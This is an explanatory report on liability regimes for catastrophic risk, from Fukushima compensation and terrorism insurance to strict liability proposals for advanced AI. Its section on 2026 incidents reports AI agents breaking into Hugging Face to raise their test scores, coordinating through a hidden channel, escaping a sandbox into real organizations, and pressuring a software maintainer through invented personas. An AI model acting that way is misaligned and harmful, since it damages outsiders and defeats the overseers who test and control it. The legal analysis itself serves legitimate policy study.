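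Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, and well over 100,000 people left their homes. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while the American Nuclear Society puts the accident's damage at over $200 billion. Japanese law excused an operator from liability if an exceptionally severe natural disaster caused an accident, but the government decided that the earthquake and tsunami did not qualify. TEPCO therefore owed many times more than its insurance or its own assets could pay.

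The government had reasons to avoid a TEPCO bankruptcy. The company supplied electricity to the Tokyo region and had to control the damaged reactors, and in a bankruptcy its bondholders would have been paid before accident victims. In August 2011, parliament passed a law that set up a public corporation to finance compensation. The government gives the corporation bonds, which the corporation cashes when TEPCO needs money for victims. In 2012 the corporation bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO's shares, which gave it just over half of the votes.

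TEPCO had paid more than ¥11 trillion in claims by 2025, including the cost of decontaminating land. That is over 90 times the required security. In December 2023, the government raised its estimate of the accident's total cost to ¥23.4 trillion: ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, ¥4 trillion for decontamination, ¥2.2 trillion for storing contaminated soil and ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors. It agreed to finance up to ¥15.4 trillion, which covers everything except the dismantling.

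All of Japan's nuclear operators, not only TEPCO, repay this money through yearly contributions to the corporation, and TEPCO pays an additional amount that depends on its profits. Electricity customers bear part of the cost through their bills. The government plans to recover the cost of decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares, but the share price would have to be much higher than it has been for most of the time since the accident. Taxes fund the soil storage and the interest on the government's borrowing.

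In effect, Japan created a retrospective pool to pay for an accident that had already happened. Companies that had nothing to do with the Fukushima plant had to contribute under rules that had not existed when it failed. They also had less money than usual, because every reactor in Japan had shut down by May 2012 and the utilities had to buy expensive fuel for other power stations.

Victims did better than they would have if the state had let TEPCO go bankrupt. Unlimited liability preserved their claims, but the state borrowed most of the money to pay them. A country that relies on this approach needs a government rich enough to lend trillions of yen for several decades.

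### The terrorism insurance backstop

Terrorism creates correlated losses for insurers, since one attack can destroy many insured buildings and injure thousands of workers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism insurance almost disappeared in the United States. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), under which the government shares very large losses with insurers. According to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026), commercial property and liability insurers must offer terrorism cover, but businesses do not have to buy it.

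The Treasury Secretary first has to certify an attack as an act of terrorism, which is possible only if it causes more than $5 million of insured losses. The government pays only if certified attacks cost the insurance industry more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer also has a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%. The programme doesn't cover insured losses above $100 billion a year.

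Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in these premiums and an attack leads to $700 million in claims. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance, but it may have to recover its money afterwards. If insurers' own share of the losses is below a set level, now roughly $50 billion, the Treasury must make commercial policyholders pay a surcharge. After a moderately large attack, it collects 140% of what it paid, so it would collect $560 million to recover the $400 million. Taxpayers bear a lasting cost only after an attack so large that insurers' own share exceeds the set level.

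This arrangement suits correlated losses because the government can borrow far more than an insurer and spread repayment over years. But it gives businesses little reason to protect their buildings, because the surcharge does not depend on how vulnerable a building is. The insurer still has some reason to charge more for vulnerable buildings, because it pays a deductible and a 20% share.

The programme has never paid a claim, so it has mainly served to keep insurance on sale. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, terrorism exclusions in many policies took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The nuclear pool, American Nuclear Insurers, also relies on the programme. It covers terrorism at reactors, but would probably replace its separate limits for each site with one shared limit if the programme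 ended.

The current law expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it until 2034, and on 28 September the Senate passed its own bill extending it to 2034, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. The two bills differ on important thresholds, so Congress still had to agree on one version. For example, the House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026).

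### Guaranty funds for failed insurers

Compulsory insurance does not help victims if the insurer goes bankrupt. American states deal with this through guaranty funds, which pay claims against failed insurers. Most collect money only after a failure, by charging the other insurers in proportion to the premiums they receive in the state. New York instead builds up its fund for property and liability insurance in advance.

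Suppose an insurer fails with $300 million of unpaid claims in a state where the other insurers collect $20 billion a year in premiums. An insurer with a tenth of those premiums would pay $30 million toward the claims. States usually limit this charge to about 2% of premiums a year, or $400 million here, so claims above that amount would take more than a year to cover. Many states let insurers recover the money through higher premiums or lower taxes, which moves much of the cost to policyholders and taxpayers.

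These funds suit house fires and car crashes better than catastrophes. In many states, they pay at most $300,000 on most property and liability claims, although they generally pay injured workers in full. They often exclude claims by very large companies and claims on policies from unlicensed specialist insurers. Those insurers cover many of the unusual risks that ordinary insurers refuse, so people harmed by a new technology might get nothing from a guaranty fund if its insurer failed.

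### Do members of a pool watch each other?

In the ten-company example, the other nine would save $4.5 million a year if they could make the tenth take a precaution. This suggests that pooling might lead competitors to inspect one another. The usual example is the American nuclear industry, whose utilities share liability through Price-Anderson and inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

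The utilities founded INPO in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant every two years or so. They watch operators at work, examine maintenance and training, and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but discusses them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

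*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, takes its title from the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against them all. Rees argued that this shared danger led them to accept common standards, and that pressure from other executives changed how plants operated. Many utilities had run their reactors much like coal-fired power stations until INPO taught them to study small faults at every plant before these could combine into an accident.

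The plants did become more reliable. In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Fewer sudden shutdowns usually mean fewer chances for a serious accident to begin, though the shutdown rate does not directly measure how likely an accident is.

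The shared liability fund probably explains little of this improvement. The retrospective premium had existed for four years when an accident frightened the utilities into setting up INPO, and it was then only $5 million per reactor. Even today's $158 million is small compared with the cost of a long shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so closing it for a year would cost its owner about twice the maximum premium in lost revenue.

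Government regulation is a more likely cause. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed more of its own inspectors at plants. Rees himself thought INPO depended on the NRC's power. The ignored warnings that eventually led to a chief executive losing his job were about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. They had little effect until the NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty.

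Owners also had a financial reason to improve, because a reactor that keeps running makes more money. Operators learned from experience, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that could keep the profits from higher output. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety worsened after these sales, and it improved on some measures. All American utilities with nuclear plants joined INPO, so there is no group of similar plants outside it to compare them with.

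Guaranty funds are a better comparison because states introduced them at different times. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997) found in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* that insurers' investments became riskier after states introduced the funds. If sharing losses had made insurers watch one another, they should have taken fewer risks. The increase in risk was significant among insurers owned by shareholders, who gain when a risky investment succeeds, but not among those owned by their policyholders.

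Insurers had little power to monitor each other. They could not inspect a rival's accounts at will or expel it from the fund, and they could often pass the cost of its failure to someone else. The utilities had inspectors, ratings and a regulator that could close a plant. Most also had a local monopoly in the 1980s, so they lost few customers by sharing safety information. Competing companies would be more reluctant to let each other inspect their operations. A legislature that wants pool members to monitor one another therefore has to give them inspection rights and a way to penalise careless members, and make them bear enough of the cost to have a reason to use both.

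## Strict liability for advanced AI under present and proposed law

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Lawyers had debated for years how liability law would treat such an event, and the break-in gave them an actual example.

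### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. A later lawsuit, relying partly on OpenAI's own account, alleges that the company ran the tests without its classifiers, the programs meant to stop high-risk hacking. It also alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to get data that would raise their test scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. He describes the known data loss as fairly benign, since the agents took answers to a test.

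An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq describes two further cases. Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had been doing hacking exercises in a supposedly isolated environment. An outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet, and a model got into the systems of three real organizations. Two of the organizations did not know until Anthropic called. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 test sessions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online personas to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so the actions could not be blamed on a failure of isolation.

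More incidents came to light in the autumn. Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications to the US State Department and a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, notes that neither had much effect, because the applications were incomplete and the police treated the tip as spam. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

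### Is running such agents abnormally dangerous?

If a court treated this work as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, the victims would not have to prove carelessness. Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that a judge, rather than a jury, would decide whether it was abnormally dangerous. Much would depend on how the judge described the activity. A claimant would describe it as running hundreds of hacking agents, without safeguards, on machines that could reach the internet, while OpenAI would prefer to describe it as "developing and testing software".

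The first question is how likely harm is. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of the British institute's sessions, and a contractor whose blasts threw rock onto neighbouring land that often could hardly call the risk small. But the institute studies the dangers of powerful models and was testing such models, so its results do not establish how often an agent takes such actions in ordinary tasks like booking a flight. That rate would matter to a court that defined the activity broadly.

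Claimants would find it harder to show that the harm is severe enough. They can argue that courts consider how bad an accident is likely to be, and that an agent able to break into a technology company might also break into a hospital. But courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury or damage to property. Porcaro supports strict liability for advanced AI but concedes that stolen data and financial loss fit the doctrine poorly. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects.

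The court must then ask whether reasonable care would remove the risk. Mondaq's article argues that it would not, since two of the best-funded AI companies failed to contain their models and the British agents misbehaved even when the test was working as designed. However, OpenAI had switched off a safeguard and Anthropic's partner had misconfigured a network. Ordinary care might have prevented both breaches, just as the appeal court in the Chicago tank-car case thought inspection could have prevented the leak. The British institute could likewise have kept its agents off the open internet. That precaution is less useful for agents sold to the public, because most of them need the internet to do their work.

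The more evidence claimants produce that a developer was reckless with safety, the more easily the developer can reply that negligence law can deal with the problem. Claimants can plead strict liability and negligence in the alternative, but the same facts will not help both claims equally.

Common usage is the hardest factor to apply because the result depends on how broadly the activity is described. Very few companies can train a frontier model, and fewer still release hundreds of hacking agents at once, so the activity is about as rare as blasting on the narrow description. It may be as common as driving on the broad one, since businesses and households use AI agents every day and security firms routinely attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

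The commentary to the Third Restatement strengthens the defence by suggesting that an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on, as long as it is pervasive in the community, like the supply of electricity through wires. A developer could argue that its models now reach most workplaces in the same way. The best reply is that the public uses finished products, while the July agents were experimental and lacked the usual safeguards. That distinction would help Hugging Face, but it would do little for someone injured by an agent on general sale. If the distinction fails, developers will avoid strict liability because AI is widely used, which is the result Shavell criticized.

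A network connection is a reasonable equivalent of physical location when asking whether software is run in a suitable place. Running it on a machine connected to the internet rather than an isolated one is like working on a city street rather than in a remote quarry. Developers would reply that the internet is the normal place for software to run.

Finally, a court following the Second Restatement would weigh the activity's value. Mondaq's article concludes that the value of testing does not outweigh the danger to outsiders who never agreed to take part. But developers test a model's hacking ability partly to learn how dangerous it is before release, and they might test less if a rule made testing very expensive. This factor favours claimants more clearly if they challenge only testing done without safeguards on connected machines, because the developer could learn much the same thing more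 safely.

Under present law, a strict liability claim for loss of data alone would probably fail. A claim would be stronger if it involved physical damage and a narrowly described activity. A legislature could settle the matter by adding loss of data to the harms covered and listing the activities subject to strict liability, for instance "operating AI systems capable of autonomous cyberattack on a network connected to the internet".

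### Suits and rulings so far

None of the main lawsuits over the agent incidents relies on this doctrine. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law and that this was also unfair competition. It is asking for a court order against further unauthorized access, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Because Hugging Face is not a party, LASST has to show a loss of its own. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

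In November, four other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. These claimants are also asking for an injunction.

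California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. A Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses the company of misleading consumers about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. The nuisance claim requires some of the same weighing as the Restatement factors, because the state argues that the danger to businesses and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

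The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the court could count violations differently. The state also wants any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and an injunction could cost the company far more than the penalties.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, after reviewing the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of a university shooting. Its claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. In late September, the state cited the Hugging Face attack when it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside approval. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* questions whether such an order would have any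 force outside Florida.

By mid-November, no court had decided whether a developer is liable for what an agent does on its own. The closest rulings concern chatbots. In a case against Character.AI, a federal court in Florida declined in 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment and let product liability claims proceed. In a similar case, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, are suing OpenAI for strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Courts have yet to settle whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, also covers AI companies.

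Character.AI later filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn's newsletter, so even a claimant who wins may collect little.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing rules for software. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

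The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device, as a download or through the cloud. A manufacturer is liable without proof of fault if a defect in its product causes harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and its protection against hackers.

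Suppose a family uses an AI system to control its boiler, and the boiler overheats and burns down the house. The family cannot see inside the software, but if they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. It presumes the same if the system obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

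The records may still be too complex for any expert to explain. If this makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove its case, it needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the fire, and the court will presume the rest. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions address much of the complaint that nobody can prove what went wrong inside an AI model.

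A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from something still under the manufacturer's control, such as a software update or the lack of a necessary one. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This "development risk" defence matters a great deal for AI, because dangerous behaviour may surprise even experts. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets states keep such exclusions or, within limits, add them for particular kinds of product.

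The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, though insurers that have paid them and groups acting for them can also bring claims. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover the defective product itself, property used only for work, or data used for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and income lost because of a website failure are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business.

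Three facts would each have prevented Hugging Face from claiming under these rules: it is a company, it lost professional data, and OpenAI had not yet placed the experimental agents on the market.

The directive still makes liability depend on a defect, largely because it covers almost everything that people buy. Without that requirement, a knife manufacturer would have to pay for every cut finger. The requirement works less well for an AI model that does what its user wants, such as explaining chemistry to a poisoner, because the claimant has to prove what safety the public was entitled to expect.

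Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet did not approve its bill until December 2025, halfway through the time allowed. France was ten years late in transposing the 1985 directive. Until a state transposes the directive, a victim generally cannot rely on it against a private company. National courts must try to interpret existing law to fit the directive, but they cannot rewrite a statute.

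### Efforts to go further in Europe and Britain

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, together with compulsory insurance. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would still have required victims to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

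The dispute resumed in October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the issue divided the coalition supporting the Commission's president. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, pointed out that parts of the AI Act were not yet in force. But the Act mostly sets safety duties for companies and does not give victims a right to compensation.

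The supporters want different things. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, wants to bring back the withdrawn directive, which would still require victims to prove fault. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development. That would fill a gap, since the July agents never reached the market. Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so the idea has some industry support.

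Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's 1985 directive. The Act refers to "goods", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes software supplied without a disc or device. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, began a review of the Act in 2025 and planned a consultation for the second half of 2026. Unless Parliament changes the law, a British family whose house was burned down by a cloud-based system might first have to argue that the system was a product.

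### American statutes and bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST relies on this rule against OpenAI.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, and claimants must still show that the defendant broke another law. LASST relies on an anti-hacking law that covers a person who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission. OpenAI could accept that its agents' autonomy is no defence and still argue that it did not know what they were doing. The court's response to that argument will help to show how much AB 316 helps claimants.

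US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Like the EU directive, it bases liability on what is wrong with the product. A year later, Hawley told a Senate hearing that lawmakers might still need to clarify who is liable for AI agents, The Indian Express reported.

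A Rhode Island bill from 2025, S 358, came closer to true strict liability. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to find him a cheap hotel room, and it hacks a hotel's booking system. A human assistant who did that would have committed a tort, so under the bill the developer would have to compensate the hotel, however carefully it had trained the model, unless the man had intended or expected the hacking. This rule resembles an employer's liability for its staff and avoids the question of whether AI is abnormally dangerous. But the developer would pay nothing for accidents in which the agent behaved as a careful person would have. The bill did not pass in the 2025 session.

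Other lawmakers have wanted to reduce liability for developers that follow good practice. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a defence against injury and property claims to developers certified by an approved private body. Legislators later amended the bill heavily, so the early drafts are not a reliable guide to whether certified developers have a safe harbour under the enacted law. The effect of any such bill depends on whether a certificate defeats a claim outright, creates a presumption of reasonable care or merely counts as evidence. A complete defence would remove the developer's incentive to fix dangers that the certifier had missed. Applying such a defence to the July tests would also have made little sense if the certificate covered only models on sale.

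Federal policy has moved both away from and toward developer liability. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override some state AI laws, including those that make developers liable for misuse by third parties, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence Framework*. After the agent incidents, President Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said of hacking by AI systems, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's October article *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

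A month later, the task force recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage companies to report incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this to an official who spoke anonymously about a private meeting. The recommendation is not law, and it concerns action by agencies, not lawsuits by victims or states.

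The concern behind it is reasonable. Four days after that meeting, California sued OpenAI, using the company's own reports of more than 80 incidents. Other developers may conclude it is safer to say less. But a general reduction in liability also protects companies from the consequences of the harm itself. A narrower rule could stop claimants from using a promptly filed report as evidence, while leaving them free to prove the incident in other ways. It could also punish companies that conceal incidents.

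### Weil's proposal for near misses

Ordinary damages cannot deter a loss that no company could pay for or that no court would survive to judge. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, plus punitive damages for near misses. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish. Weil would use them to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophic loss when something less serious goes wrong.

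Let *p* be the chance that a system causes a loss too large to compensate, *H* the size of that loss, and *q* the chance that the system causes a smaller accident for which a court can award damages. The punitive award after the smaller accident should be

*D = pH/q*.

Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is $10 million of expected harm. If there is also a one-in-100 chance of a smaller accident, punitive damages for that accident must be $1 billion, because 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. The company then faces the same expected cost as society before it releases the system. If it could halve both risks for $4 million, it would save $5 million in expected punitive damages, so it would pay for the precaution.

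The formula works badly if a company can prevent small accidents without preventing large ones. Suppose a filter blocks clumsy hacking attempts and cuts *q* from 1% to 0.1%, but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. With the award fixed at $1 billion, the company's expected payment falls from $10 million to $1 million. The award would have to rise to $10 billion to keep the expected payment the same. Weil proposes imposing the largest awards for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. These might include an agent's escape from a test environment but would not include a chatbot's libel.

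A jury would also have to estimate *p*, which experts dispute. If one witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 100,000, the award could range from $100 million to $10 billion. Weil told Filan that juries do not have to be precise, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. Juries would ask what risk the company should have recognized when it released the system, taking some account of how the system later failed.

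That reply holds only if companies can pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, but half of juries award $2 billion and the other half award nothing. The average award is correct, but a company with only $1.2 billion pays an average of $600 million, so it has too little reason to be careful.

American constitutional law is another obstacle to large punitive awards for near misses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. A $1 billion award would therefore need at least $111 million of ordinary damages, and a near miss may cause very little. The court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, and in 1993 it upheld an award 526 times the actual loss. But it has also held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people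 outside the case, who would include most of those threatened by a catastrophe.

Courts also generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. A company that took every known precaution would therefore owe compensation under strict liability, but no punitive damages. Weil accepts that his scheme needs a change in the law. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limits.

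Solvency may be the most serious problem. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, a figure close to what US agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $1 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident were again 1 in 100, the award would be $100 billion. As Weil understands it, insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, so the defendant could be unable to pay even the award meant to replace uncollectable damages. Spreading the cost over more frequent accidents would help, but only if such accidents happen before the catastrophe.

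The proposal is more convincing for moderately small risks and rich companies than for the worst risks. Weil would also allow safety rules, provided the statute stated that complying with them did not block lawsuits.

### Innovation, open models and misuse

Critics of strict liability argue that developers would abandon useful products, for the same reason that the chlorine company would not build a tank for the waterworks. American officials also worry about falling behind China. A country can apply strict liability to foreign companies that sell products there, although it may struggle to collect damages from them.

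Under strict liability, a company can still sell an agent if customers will pay a price that covers the expected cost of accidents. The argument for protection from liability is stronger where a model has large benefits for science or public health but little commercial value. A government could support that work directly and leave liability in place for the rest.

Open models are a harder case for strict liability. Anyone can download and change them, so their developers cannot withdraw a dangerous version or watch how people use it, and may earn nothing from most users. Kahn lists the possible loss of open-source AI among the main drawbacks of strict liability. He also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets, perhaps because a developer that must pay for accidents would rather control the final product itself.

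Supporters of strict liability can answer that a developer chooses whether to publish a model, and that the choice is more dangerous because a published model cannot be recalled. Exempting publishers would also let companies escape liability by publishing models they would otherwise have kept under control. Still, a university group that released a small model could not pay for the damage from a major cyberattack, and the threat of liability might stop harmless research. A legislature could apply strict liability only to models above a threshold of dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help. The EU's exemption for open-source software depends instead on whether the software is supplied commercially, so it would protect even a very dangerous non-commercial model.

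Holding developers liable for deliberate misuse may be unfair. In more than 30 lawsuits, plaintiffs blame OpenAI for its chatbot's part in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. A developer can object that the killer was responsible, and that car manufacturers don't have to pay when a driver runs someone over on purpose. The traditional rule for abnormally dangerous activities partly supports this objection. Under the Second Restatement, someone who uses explosives remains liable when another person's carelessness contributes to the accident, but the rule less clearly covers deliberate harm.

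Supporters reply that criminals seldom have enough money to compensate their victims, while the developer can build safeguards that make the crime harder. This argument is persuasive where the model gave the criminal an ability they would otherwise have lacked, such as writing a computer worm. If the model only repeated information readily found in library books, the argument is weak, and a claim should fail because the model made no difference to the harm. Courts would have to examine causation case by case, so victims of misuse would still face a long argument about it under strict liability.

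## Choosing the responsible party among AI developers, deployers and users

Most proposals for strict AI liability would make the developer pay. But by the time a model harms someone, other companies may have altered it, run it on their own servers or built a product around it. Each of them could have prevented some accidents that the developer could not.

### What each party can see and prevent

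Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot for medical advice. A developer trained the underlying model to do many kinds of work, and a health software company then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on medical questions. A cloud company hosts the model, the hospital deploys it, and a patient asks how many painkillers she can safely take. Real chains can be longer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that several deployers may work in sequence or in parallel.

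The developer knows most about the model. It chose the training data, ran the safety tests and can retrain the model if it finds a dangerous flaw. Some precautions work best when the developer takes them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of preventing a model from repeating sensitive training data, which a developer can do more reliably than the companies that build on the model. But the developer may not know that a hospital is using its model, let alone how ill the patients are.

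The software company can test the model on medical questions, but it sees little of the original training and may accidentally weaken the developer's safeguards. The cloud company knows who is paying for computing power and can switch the service off, though it normally has no reason to read patients' questions. The hospital can have a nurse check any answer about doses, or block the chatbot from answering such questions. Only the patient knows whether she has already taken pills, but she has little chance of spotting a wrong answer.

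Someone injured by a medical chatbot's answer may struggle to show whose mistake it was. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses such a chatbot and concludes that the harm may not trace back to any particular setting in the model. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and deployer of AI built for a single task often work together and can both foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further from the eventual harm.

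Any party that the law exempts from liability has too little reason to prevent accidents. This is true of reactor suppliers, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI. Making only one party liable therefore does more harm when the others control important precautions.

A nuclear reactor has one licensed operator at one site, whereas an AI model can be downloaded, altered and run in thousands of places by people unknown to its developer. Tran also points out that reactor operators are large companies, while an AI deployer may be a start-up in a poor country, and considers it nearly infeasible to choose one responsible party in such a fragmented industry. This seems too pessimistic for catastrophes, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The argument is more convincing for ordinary accidents, where the precautions taken by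 a deployer, such as a hospital, may matter as much as the developer's.

### Trout's plan for one liable developer

Trout's 2024 proposal is the closest AI equivalent of nuclear channelling. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap, and require them to insure against that liability. Trout defines these occurrences as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might identify them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or damage to critical infrastructure, but Trout does not set any thresholds.

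Trout chooses the developer as the responsible party because studies of smaller AI accidents tend to find that it can prevent harm at the lowest cost. They also find that a deployer can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know much more than the deployer. Strict liability would remove most of the developer's defences, but the developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit their losses.

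Under exclusive liability, victims could not sue the hospital or the cloud company. As with reactors, insurers could then commit all their available cover to one party. The cap would keep premiums affordable. Trout thinks this is worthwhile partly because advanced AI could bring large benefits to people who do not pay for it.

Compulsory insurance would also correct for what economists call the winner's curse. If ten developers each estimate how dangerous a new kind of model is, the one with the lowest estimate will probably release it first, and that estimate is likely to be too low. Before the release, this developer would have to pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate. Making everyone buy cover also prevents safer companies from dropping out and leaving insurers with only the worst risks.

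Trout acknowledges that his scheme could not replace regulation. It also leaves out losses that no insurer could cover, for which he proposes the government as insurer of last resort in a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024). He concedes that liability would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, but argues that the industry will tend toward monopoly anyway. That argument looks weaker in 2026, when several large companies sell competing models.

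### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a template bill for American states. The bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. In a state that passed it, courts hearing catastrophic harm cases would no longer need to decide whether these activities are abnormally dangerous.

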